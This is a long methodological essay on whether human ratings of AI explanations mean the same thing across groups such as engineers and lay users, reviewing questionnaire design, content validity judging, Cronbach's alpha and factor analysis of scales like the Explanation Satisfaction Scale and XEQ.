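# Do human judgments of AI explanation quality measure the same thing in different populations?

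## What studies of AI explanations measure, and why comparing groups is difficult

Explainable AI is research on how to show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works more generally. An AI explanation is what people are shown, such as a heatmap, a list of influential features or a sentence. Researchers often evaluate explanations with user studies, in which people see explanations and rate them, answer questions about the system or perform a task with it. Some researchers then compare groups, such as experts and lay users or people in different countries. In doing so, they assume that a score means the same thing in each group.

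Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system lists with each refusal the features that counted most against the applicant. Engineers and lay users read some of these lists and rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they understand how the system reached its decision. The engineers average 3.2 and the lay users 4.1.

The lay users' higher ratings could have several explanations besides the list serving them better. Lay users may have a lower standard for what counts as understanding. An engineer who knows how much a short list leaves out might mark 3 while understanding more of the system than a lay user who marks 4. The two groups may also hold much the same view but use the scale differently, perhaps because the lay users tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, or because the engineers avoid the end points. Psychologists call such habits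 response styles. Or the lay users may have been rating something else, such as how tidy the display looked.

What the bank should do depends on which interpretation is right. If the lay users understood more, it can keep the list and build something more detailed for its engineers. If they have a lower standard, the 4.1 is more a reason for concern, because people who wrongly think they understand a refusal are less likely to challenge it. The two averages can't show which interpretation is right, but further data might. Lay users who understood more should also be better at predicting the system's decision on a new application, while a response style should also appear in answers to questions unrelated to loans.

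### Explanations, ratings and tests

The bank's list is a feature attribution, an explanation that shows which inputs pushed the output one way or the other. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and found that this approach was the most prominent. Their examples include the past sales behind a forecast of lemonade demand and the pixels that led an image classifier to its label. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as having €4,000 less debt, which would have led the system to approve the loan. A textual explanation gives the reasons in words, such as "The system refused this application mainly because the debts are high for the income." The categories overlap, since counterfactuals are usually given as text, and many of the explanations in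 the review combined text with graphics.

Engineers can evaluate an explanation without human participants by computing how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that this assumes more accurate explanations produce better human understanding. User studies examine people directly and produce two kinds of score.

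A rating records an opinion. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints, respondents mark how far they agree with statements such as "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works". In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants received AI recommendations for cooking an egg. Without an explanation, they rated their understanding of the recommendations at 3.38 out of 5 on average, and their understanding of the egg-cooking machine at 3.12. With an explanation, the averages were 3.92 and 3.70. It made no difference whether the explanation was given as a picture, as rules or in ordinary language.

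In that study, having an explanation raised ratings by a little over half a point. If one group of people habitually rates half a point higher than another, that habit produces a difference about as large as the effect of the explanation. This matters little in an experiment that randomly assigns people to conditions, because generous and stingy raters end up in every condition. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be engineers, so rating habits can distort a comparison between engineers and other people.

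A test asks questions that have correct answers. In forward simulation, for example, a person predicts what the AI will output for a new case. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants instead saw three image classifiers that made identical decisions on five images, so that only the explanations differed, and picked the one they thought would be most accurate on images they had not seen. The researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations, so participants could presumably do well by spotting which heatmap highlighted the relevant part of the picture. That may not be the same skill as predicting what a classifier will do next.

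People's self-rated understanding of an AI system can differ from their tested understanding, which is how well they answer questions about the system's behaviour. In *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend collecting both, because comparing them identifies people who are over- or under-confident and who may rely on the system too much or too little. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) favours tests as less subjective and easier to compare across studies. Test scores may still not be comparable across groups of people, because a question can be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as an unfamiliar technical word.

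At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith, who had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, urged researchers to separate understanding of the explanation from understanding of the output and of the model. A lay user can fully understand the bank's list without knowing how the model works. The seminar report also suggests, in a note on measuring trust, that lay people may not distinguish between a system and its individual explanations. This is only a suggestion, but if it is right, the engineers could be rating the list while the lay users rate the bank's whole system.

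### When a difference in scores is a difference in understanding

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological attributes, has terms for these problems. A construct is an attribute that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as satisfaction with an explanation. An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire or test. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that inferring a construct from observable data always requires assumptions, which researchers should state and test before they use the resulting numbers.

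Reliability is how consistently a score measures something, defined as the share of the score's variance that is not random error. One common check, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes, is to measure the same people twice and see whether their scores are stable. If the lay users rated the same list again a week later and their scores ranked them in a completely different order, the bank could learn very little about any of them from their ratings.

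Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. This definition follows the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which AERA publishes with two other American professional associations. A person could rate explanations very consistently by how tidy the display is, and the score would still be a poor measure of understanding. Under this definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, not to the questionnaire itself. The *Standards* also describe two problems that make a score less valid. A score can miss part of the construct, as when a questionnaire on understanding asks only about single decisions and not about the system as a whole. It can also reflect something outside the construct, such as the tidiness of the display.

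The third question is whether the ratings measure the same construct on the same scale in each group. This requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same value on the construct have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. For example, an engineer and a lay user who understand the loan system equally well should be equally likely to mark a 4. Good answers to the two earlier questions do not guarantee this. If one room has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Fahrenheit thermometer, both may be accurate, but subtracting one reading from the other does not give the difference in temperature between the rooms.

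The same problem arises outside AI. According to *A short scale for measuring attitudes towards the doctor-patient relationship*, researchers need to rule out that lay people and medical experts interpret the items differently before comparing patients with practitioners. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe a harder case, in which researchers wanted to compare soldiers' post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq but found that the relation between symptoms and answers had shifted. The researchers recommended treating the earlier and later scores as measures of separate constructs. Van De Schoot and colleagues add that strict forms of invariance rarely hold, and that researchers often ignore the issue and compare the averages.

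### Who relies on the scores

Developers use these scores to choose between explanation methods. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, lists two further uses for studies of people working with AI. The studies can guide practitioners who design decision-support systems, and they can inform policy, including rules on when AI may assist with certain human decisions. Stumpf and colleagues add auditors, who might come from an independent watchdog or a regulator. They rank tested understanding among the most important measures for an audit, because the auditor has to actually understand the system. One of their worked cases is an AI system that screens job applicants. The applicant, the hiring manager, the company's ethics department and the job centre all have an interest in whether the system is fair, but there is no reason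 to expect a rating of 4 from one to mean the same as a 4 from another.

The current practical stakes can be overstated. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper that draws on a survey of practitioners, argues that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. Still, anyone who chooses an explanation for a particular audience based on a user study relies on its scores being valid.

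### How researchers run user studies now

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a position paper by Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies and report that most of the studies fall short on reproducibility and discussion of limitations, lack a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and poorly reflect real users and settings. Their criticism applies to user studies in general, but several of these gaps are especially damaging in studies that compare groups.

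A baseline shows how people respond when they get no explanation. Without one, the bank can't tell whether its lay users would have given 4.1 anyway. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that this baseline is too easy to beat, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will raise satisfaction above it. A stricter control is a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no useful information about the system. Suppose the bank tried one, and lay users gave it 4.0 while engineers gave it 2.0. The real list would then have gained only 0.1 points among lay users but 1.2 among engineers, even though lay users gave it the higher rating. Comparing gains in this way works only if the groups' ratings differ by a constant shift along the scale. If one group also uses a narrower range of the scale, the gains are not comparable either.

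The participants and tasks in studies of AI explanations can differ from those in real use. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found many evaluations that recruited college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, and some with only two or three domain experts. When Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, narrowed 274 papers on healthcare applications to 82 user studies, they dropped 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task. Lai and colleagues' survey includes studies in which people recommended medicines for aliens. Lay people can learn such a task easily, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

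Poor reporting makes these problems hard to fix afterwards. Of the 128 papers with human evaluations that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not give the number of participants, and many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had to exclude another 19 papers for missing details. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists the same gaps, including missing information about participants' age and familiarity with AI. Suh and colleagues also describe crude evaluations that amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which leaves each respondent to decide what "explainable" means.

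The figure in the title of Suh and colleagues' paper calls for some caution. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the 18,254 they identified on explainability, but they searched only titles and abstracts for signs of human involvement. Pičulin and colleagues analysed almost five times as many papers with user studies, so 128 is surely an undercount. Suh and colleagues calculate that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%.

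Direct comparisons between engineers and lay users are rarer still. In 56 of the 65 studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, all the participants were AI novices. Four studies used only "data experts", people who work with machine learning for analysis or research, and five used both groups. None was aimed at AI experts, the people who design the algorithms. Comparing engineers with lay users therefore mostly means comparing separate studies that used different explanations, tasks and questionnaires. A survey discussed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that results on trust and understanding are often inconsistent between studies, and attributed this mainly to differences in method.

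Studies often use participants' self-ratings to identify experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that most studies measure only how much participants think they know, and calls for more objective indicators. People who tend to give high ratings will claim both more expertise and more understanding, so their response style can make the two appear related even when they aren't.

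The questionnaires themselves have mostly had little scrutiny. Mangold and colleagues counted how many of those in their 65 studies were validated.

| What the questionnaire measured | Questionnaires | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 28 | 4 (fully or in part) |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanations | 17 | 1 |
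| Satisfaction with the explanations | 15 | 1 |
| Participants' domain expertise | 19 | 1 (in part) |

Only 26 of the 65 studies measured the usefulness of the explanations or satisfaction with them; the rest asked about the system or observed behaviour. A questionnaire counted as "validated" if someone had already tested its questions and the researchers had at most adapted them to their own system. That standard did not require anyone to have checked whether engineers and lay users interpret the questions the same way.

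## How explanation questionnaires were written, and who judged their items

Developers of a validated questionnaire define the construct, write items for it, and ask judges how relevant each item is before trying the items on users. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, recommend starting with about three times as many items as the final version needs, so that developers can discard the weak ones.

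Suppose the bank wants a questionnaire on how well its lists of features explain a refusal. Its developers might write items on whether the list is clear, complete and short enough. If nobody thinks of an item on what the applicant could change, later statistical analysis won't reveal the gap, because it can only show how answers to the existing items relate to each other. Judges review the items to find such gaps and to spot items that don't belong. Psychometricians call how well a set of items covers the construct, without straying outside it, content validity.

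### Counting the judges' votes

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to count judges' opinions in 1975. Each judge marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio is then

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and n_e is the number who marked the item as essential. If 28 of 35 judges do so, the ratio is (28 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.6. It is 1 if every judge considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do.

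The result depends on who the judges are. If three of ten engineers and nine of ten loan applicants call the item "The list tells me what I could change to get the loan" essential, the ratio is −0.4 among the engineers, 0.8 among the applicants and 0.2 for all twenty together. A panel of engineers would have rejected the item, while a mixed panel might have kept it. Anyone who saw only the pooled ratio would not know that the two groups disagreed.

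### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process being explained. By this definition, a user who has badly misunderstood a system can still be fully satisfied. Hoffman and colleagues identified seven attributes of explanations from the psychological literature: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They drafted nine items based on these attributes, eight of which are in the published scale.

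The items cover much more than the definition. Only one is directly about understanding the system. The other seven are about whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells the respondent how to use the system, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. Someone could feel they understand a system and still disagree that the explanation shows how accurate it is. Some items also fit certain users better than others. One of the bank's engineers can judge whether an explanation tells them how to use the system, but a refused applicant doesn't use it.

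The judges were 35 respondents from a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-one described themselves as researchers, professors or research managers, six as software engineers, four as graduate students and one as a test pilot, while three gave no profession. Hoffman and colleagues also count 15 computer scientists and three psychologists, who must overlap with these groups. Only the test pilot's job title suggests someone who would use such a system rather than build or study it.

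Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful but not essential" votes together with "essential" ones, whereas Lawshe counted only the "essential" votes. This makes it much easier for an item to pass. If judges circled their answers at random, a third of the votes would be for "essential", and Lawshe's ratio would be about −0.33. Including the "useful" votes would raise it to about +0.33. The table shows the average ratios Hoffman and colleagues report for different groups of judges, along with the share of favourable votes each ratio implies.

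| Judges | Average ratio | Implied share of "essential" or "useful" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.60 | 80% |
| "Others" | 0.57 | 79% |
| People with PhDs | 0.43 | 72% |
| "Researchers" | 0.43 | 72% |
| For comparison: random circling | 0.33 | 67% |

They cite 0.50 as the critical value for the average ratio, but accept the lower figures because their sample was relatively large. A larger panel does justify a lower threshold. If 35 judges each tossed a coin, 23 or more favourable votes (a ratio of at least 0.31) would occur less than one time in twenty. But that calculation assumes that a careless judge favours an item half the time, and under the looser count a careless judge would favour it two thirds of the time. The judges with PhDs favoured items not much more often than that. The ratios also don't show how many judges thought any particular item was essential.

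The computer scientists and electrical engineers agreed with each other more than the psychologists did. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to the psychologists' high ratings for the item on usefulness to one's goals. That explanation is slightly odd, because votes in favour of an item should raise a group's ratio. Three psychologists are also very few to generalise from, but the result hints that professions differ in what they want from an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also published a checklist for researchers to judge explanations before users see them. It covers every topic in the satisfaction scale except usefulness to the user's goals, which the psychologists had rated highly.

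The vote did not eliminate any items. Hoffman and colleagues dropped only one, about irrelevant details, because many judges found it confusing. It was also the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will look satisfied on the remaining eight. The bank's lay users could have reached their 4.1 this way.

Another item changed between the vote and publication. The judges saw "I understand this explanation of how the … works", with a slot for the system's name. The published item is "From the explanation, I understand how the … works". The change shifted the item from understanding the explanation to understanding the system. These are two of the things that Speith, at the Dagstuhl seminar, urged researchers to distinguish.

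Hoffman and colleagues report that the scale is internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of reliability that rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. It is unclear whose answers they used to calculate it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the average correlation they report between items, 0.71, which for eight items would normally mean an alpha of about 0.95.

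They then tested whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's institute, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts produced the good explanations. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. According to the bad hurricane explanation, for example, the computer looks up the most common path of earlier hurricanes from the same location.

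Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. Hoffman and colleagues call this a large but only marginally significant effect, and report F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. Those two numbers are inconsistent, because an F of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since an F of 4.55 would give 0.077. The volunteers also can't have used the scale in its published form, because its eight items are worth at most 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, which is below the reported average of 42.75.

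Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the judges' votes and this trial that the scale is valid. But the trial only suggests that eight people at a research institute can recognise deliberately bad explanations. None of the explanations came from an AI system, and nobody compared different kinds of users. Baer and colleagues remark that the scale lacks psychometric validation, which seems fair on this evidence.

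### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, wrote the System Causability Scale with medicine in mind. "Causability" is their term for how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a specified context of use. They modelled their ten items on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire for quickly checking whether a product is easy to use. Half of that scale's statements are complaints, such as that the system is unnecessarily complex. Holzinger and colleagues worded all of theirs so that agreement counts in favour of the explanation, as in "I did not need support to understand the explanations". The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50, so a person who strongly agrees with everything gets 1.

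Several items are worded as if the respondent were a professional. Respondents rate statements such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" and "I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base". They also rate whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors, and whether they could do without further references such as medical guidelines. A patient has no obvious way to answer some of these. Suppose a patient marks the neutral 3 on these four items and 5 on the other six, for a score of 0.84. A doctor who is just as pleased with the explanation, but can answer every item and marks 5 on each, scores 1. The difference would come from the wording of the items.

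Holzinger and colleagues report no panel of judges. They illustrate the scale with ratings from one doctor at the Ottawa Hospital, who used it to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from age, cholesterol, smoking and a few other inputs. The ratings added up to 43 out of 50, or 0.86. This example shows how to calculate a score but not what the score measures. Holzinger and colleagues were still working on an evaluation study at the time. Other researchers later calculated content validity ratios for an Italian translation.

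### Later questionnaires and the role of users

Later developers relied more on data from respondents. Vilone and Longo, in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023), piloted a questionnaire, refined it, and analysed how answers to different items were related. The final version has 12 items, according to Rossberg and colleagues. As evidence of construct validity, Vilone and Longo compared people's answers with quantitative metrics. This comparison is informative only if the metrics track what makes an explanation good for people, which is close to the assumption that Baer and colleagues question. The wording may also favour specialists. In one item, respondents say whether they needed external support, such as books or another person, "to understand the explanatory method", but a loan applicant may not realise that the bank has an explanatory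 method.

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, gave users more influence over the items. They define technology transparency as users having the information they want about a technology, and they measure it with two scales of ten items each. On one, people rate how transparent a product seems to them, and on the other, how transparent it should be. The researchers took the topics from the literature, but 191 users then rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot on a longer list of 21 items and commented on the wording. The researchers used these ratings and comments to choose the final items, while trying to keep the main topics covered.

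The item on what personal data a product uses correlated relatively weakly with the rest, but the researchers kept it because personal data had mattered especially to users in earlier studies. They dropped an item on the product's limitations, partly because a participant pointed out that it makes little sense for a washing machine. A questionnaire that has to work for every product can therefore lose items that matter most for one of them. An AI chatbot's limitations, for example, may be one of the most useful things to know about it.

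Experts tried the scales only after this selection. The 23 user experience professionals found them easy to use, though nine wanted more insight into the reasons for people's answers. Hein and colleagues added open questions in response but did not change the ten items. Like the two older scales, theirs has no reversed items, on which agreement counts against the product. They left these out deliberately, because reversed items would be harder to use and could add variation of their own.

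In a final study, 73 people, three quarters of them students, talked to a humanoid robot that appeared to guess their age and identify a flower. A hidden operator controlled the robot and had it give each person's true age plus one year. People rated the robot's transparency at 4.69 out of 7 on average when it explained how it did these tasks, compared with 3.96 when it gave no explanation, so the explanation that raised the ratings was false. Hein and colleagues state that their scales measure perceived transparency and can't determine whether a technology is actually transparent. The result is still a warning against reading such ratings as a sign of understanding.

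Rossberg and colleagues, at University College Cork, consulted experts and lay people about the items. Their questionnaire measures how well people think they understand a single input feature, such as "credit score" or "neoplasm stage", before anyone builds a model with it. They interviewed six experts with at least a master's degree, selected by academic credentials and through personal networks. They then held two focus groups with five lay people in total, and collected comments on the wording from another 89. This last group complained most often about long items and difficult vocabulary, so the researchers simplified the language and removed three items. Finally, 1,440 people from six English-speaking countries each rated three features.

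The focus groups made two substantial proposals. The first was that people should understand how changing a feature would affect the outcome, for example that more debt makes a refusal more likely. Rossberg and colleagues added items on this. The second was that people should rate whether a feature is fair, because some features, such as a postcode in a mortgage decision, can introduce bias. They considered this a valid concern but left fairness out because it isn't about understanding the feature.

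### What the choice of judges does to the construct

Given their definition, Rossberg and colleagues were right to leave fairness out. A person can understand what a postcode is and still think the bank shouldn't use it. But the researchers settled on the definition before they asked any lay people, so the focus groups could only influence how to measure feature understandability. If they had first asked refused applicants what a good explanation would do for them, fairness might have been part of the construct from the start.

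The same applies more strongly to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, where researchers chose the attributes and mostly other researchers judged the items. The scale largely measures how far an explanation has the qualities that people in the field consider important. When lay users fill it in, a high average means that they saw those qualities in the explanation, but the scale may leave out things they care about more.

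In the robot study, participants most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45 out of 7) and what personal data it used (6.22). They least wanted to know how it works (5.26). Yet six of the eight items in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale refer to an explanation of how the system works, and none is about personal data. Hein and colleagues also object to having respondents rate whether the explanation is complete, because users don't always want a complete one. The robot study's participants were mostly students who had just met a robot that guessed their age, so their priorities may not carry over to explanations of a loan refusal or a diagnosis.

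Finding out how much the choice of judges matters would take an experiment in which experts and lay people vote separately on the same draft items, as in the example of the engineers and the applicants. None of the teams above did this, so it is possible that lay judges would have chosen much the same items and that the choice of judges matters less than it seems. The team behind the XEQ scale, a newer questionnaire about people's whole experience with an explainable system, also tested its items, but a test with one panel can't show whether experts and lay people would choose differently.

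Early choices can also spread because developers borrow from each other. Rossberg and colleagues adapted their item "I require no support to understand the feature" from Vilone and Longo's questionnaire. Hein and colleagues list Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 work as an inspiration for items on seven of their nine topics. Two questionnaires may therefore give similar results partly because they draw on the same earlier work.

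A reasonable defence of the older scales is that their developers meant them to be short and adaptable. Holzinger and colleagues wanted a "simple and rapid" way to evaluate an explanation, and Rossberg and colleagues describe the System Causability Scale as designed for brevity rather than absolute validity. The satisfaction scale has a blank for the name of the system being studied. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) say in the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, that they gathered earlier scales, tailored them to explainable AI, and described them in enough detail for other researchers to use.

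This is good enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know which of two displays its radiologists prefer can probably use ten quick questions, because the radiologists work in the same context and those who rate generously will presumably do so for both displays. Adaptability can become a problem when a researcher compares radiologists with patients. If the researcher changes "the context of my work" to "my situation" for the patients, they can answer the item, but the two groups are then answering different items. The researcher could instead drop the item for everyone, but would lose whatever it measured among the radiologists.

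## What factor analysis finds in ratings of explanations

Judges can decide which items look relevant, but researchers need users' answers to find out whether the items measure one thing or several. This matters for any total score, because two groups could have the same total while disagreeing on most items. For example, the bank's engineers could find the list of features more useful than the lay users do, but less complete. Researchers use factor analysis to examine whether the items measure more than one thing. It accounts for the correlations among items with one or more unobserved variables, called factors.

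### The one-factor model

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reprints an item from the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues: "This explanation of how the machine learner works seems complete". In the simplest model, a person's answer to an item like this is

x_i = τ_i + λ_i η + ε_i

Here x_i is the answer to item i, from 1 to 5, and η is the person's value on the factor, such as how satisfied they are with the explanation. The factor has no natural unit, so researchers often set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The intercept τ_i is the expected answer from a person whose factor value is zero. The loading λ_i is how much the expected answer changes when the factor rises by one unit. The remainder, ε_i, includes random slips and anything specific to the item, such as noticing that the bank's list leaves out income when the item asks about completeness.

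Suppose the completeness item has an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.8. People of average satisfaction should answer 3.4 on average, and people one standard deviation above them should average 4.2. If one of these more satisfied people marks a 3, ε is 3 − 4.2 = −1.2.

Nobody can check this equation for a single person, because only the answer is observable. But the model predicts how items correlate. If the factor is all that two items share, their correlation is the product of their standardised loadings, which are the loadings when each item also has a standard deviation of 1. Items with standardised loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. Eight items have 28 correlations between them, and the model has to reproduce them with eight loadings. The difference of 20 is the model's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the correlations could fail to fit it.

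In exploratory factor analysis, researchers infer from the data how many factors there are and which items belong to each. They often look at eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variance in the answers each successive factor accounts for. A sharp drop after the first eigenvalue suggests one dominant factor. In parallel analysis, a stricter method, researchers keep only factors with larger eigenvalues than random data would produce. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the structure in advance and test how closely it reproduces the correlations between items, ideally in answers from new people.

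Fit indices summarise how close the match is. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all items are unrelated, with 1 being the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 or 0.08. They also report a chi-squared test, but in large samples it rejects almost every model. None of these measures depends on what researchers call the factor, so the model fits equally well whether they interpret η as satisfaction or as the respondent's mood.

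### Why a high alpha does not show that there is one factor

Many developers of questionnaires rely on Cronbach's alpha instead. For M items, it is

α = M / (M − 1) × (1 − Σs_i² / s²)

where s_i is the standard deviation of item i and s is the standard deviation of the total score. When items correlate, the totals vary more than the separate items would lead one to expect, which raises alpha.

But alpha depends on the average correlation and the number of items, not on the pattern of correlations. Suppose the bank writes nine items about how tidy its list looks and nine about how well people understand the loan system. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.7, and items on different topics don't correlate at all. The 18 items then have an alpha of 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent, although they measure two unrelated things. Factor analysis would show the two groups.

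### The XEQ scale

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale for longer interactions, such as a conversation in which a refused loan applicant asks several follow-up questions. The researchers took 33 items from earlier instruments, including the satisfaction scale and the System Causability Scale, wrote seven new ones about interaction, and merged overlapping items to leave 32. They kept 18 of these after thirteen experts on explainable AI, ten from academia and three from industry, rated each item's relevance. The researchers then assigned each remaining item to one of four dimensions, which they called learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement.

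After watching one of four videos, 238 people rated the 18 items. The videos showed either a chatbot that recommends university courses or a system that handles welfare applications, each in a good version and a deliberately bad one. The bad versions gave less varied explanations, matched them poorly to what the user wanted and knew, and did little to keep the user engaged.

Alpha was 0.956, which for 18 items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.55. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first, and all items loaded between 0.59 and 0.84 in a one-factor model. These results are good evidence of a dominant factor, though Wijekoon and colleagues don't report how well the one-factor model fits.

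The individual loadings suggest that the factor is closer to satisfaction than to understanding. The item with the highest loading is "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs", and the item with the lowest is "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works". If these loadings are standardised, the factor accounts for about 71% of the variance in answers to the first item but only 34% for the second. More of the thirteen experts had considered the item on understanding relevant (twelve) than the item on explanation needs (ten).

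The evidence for the four dimensions is much weaker. Wijekoon and colleagues fitted a four-factor model and took it as support that every item loaded above 0.5 on its own dimension. But the learning and utility items would still have high loadings if those two factors correlated at 0.98, which would make them the same for practical purposes. To support four factors, the researchers would have to show that four fit better than one and that the factors don't correlate too strongly. They report neither fit indices nor correlations between the factors.

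Eight of the 18 loadings are also above 1, and the largest is 1.16. In a model like this, a standardised loading above 1 would mean that the item has a negative error variance, which is impossible, so these loadings are probably unstandardised. If so, their size depends on the unit chosen for the factor, and the 0.5 threshold has no fixed meaning. The four dimensions may help designers sort the items, but the published analysis doesn't show that users distinguish them.

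Wijekoon and colleagues recommend scoring the dimensions separately and using the scores to compare groups. In their example, a manager at a motor insurer finds that sales staff rate the system lower than customers do, especially on utility, and adds another type of explanation for the staff. But if utility isn't distinct from the common factor, the low utility score might only mean that the sales staff were less happy overall. The comparison also assumes that the items work the same way in both groups, which a factor analysis of the pooled ratings can't establish.

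### How good and bad examples create a common factor

Part of the common factor in the XEQ data comes from the design of the study. Wijekoon and colleagues analysed ratings of the good and bad videos together. People who watched a bad video had reason to rate every item lower, so the items would correlate even if they had nothing else in common.

The good versions averaged 70.96 points out of 90 and the bad ones 57.97, a difference of about 0.7 points per item. If answers to each item had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.2 points within each version and were unrelated to answers to the other items, the difference between versions would still make any two items correlate at about 0.1 and give the 18 items an alpha between 0.6 and 0.7. Wijekoon and colleagues consider 0.7 a sign of high internal consistency, so the study's design alone would bring the scale close to that threshold.

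But it can't explain the actual average correlation of about 0.55. Unless the chatbot and the welfare system received very different ratings, most of the common factor must come from differences between people who watched the same video. These people saw identical explanations, so their ratings can't differ because one explanation was better than another. The differences could still be meaningful, because the scale is supposed to measure how well an experience meets a person's own needs, and the same chatbot may help one student more than another. But they could also reflect mood, standards or response style.

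### Questionnaires that split into two factors

Ratings pooled across domains can still separate into more than one factor. Rossberg and colleagues analysed people's ratings of input features from medicine, hiring and lending together, using half of their 1,440 participants for the exploratory factor analysis and the other half for the confirmatory one. They found two factors for both numerical and categorical features. The first is about knowing what the feature means and how it is measured. The second has three items, on whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important for the outcome, and whether it is fair that it influences the outcome.

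The last item is surprising because it partly measures fairness, even though the researchers had set aside the focus groups' proposal to have people rate it. The item forms a factor with those about approving of the feature's use, not with those about knowing what the feature means.

In the confirmatory half, the two factors correlated at 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categorical ones, and a single factor fitted far worse than two. (The chi-squared value reported for this comparison is apparently that of the one-factor model alone, given by mistake, but the difference is too large for this to matter.) For numerical features, even the two-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.092, above the researchers' own limit of 0.08, which they attribute to the small number of degrees of freedom and the five-point answer scale. The main analysis treated each person's three ratings as independent,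 but the results barely changed when the researchers repeated it 500 times with one random rating per person.

The clean structure is partly a product of how the researchers selected the items. After the first exploratory analysis suggested three factors for numerical features, they removed items that loaded weakly or on two factors, discarded factors with fewer than three items, and cut items with similar wording. Still, the result suggests that people can distinguish understanding something from approving of it when the items cover both. It is less clear whether they would do so when rating an explanation, because these participants rated only the inputs.

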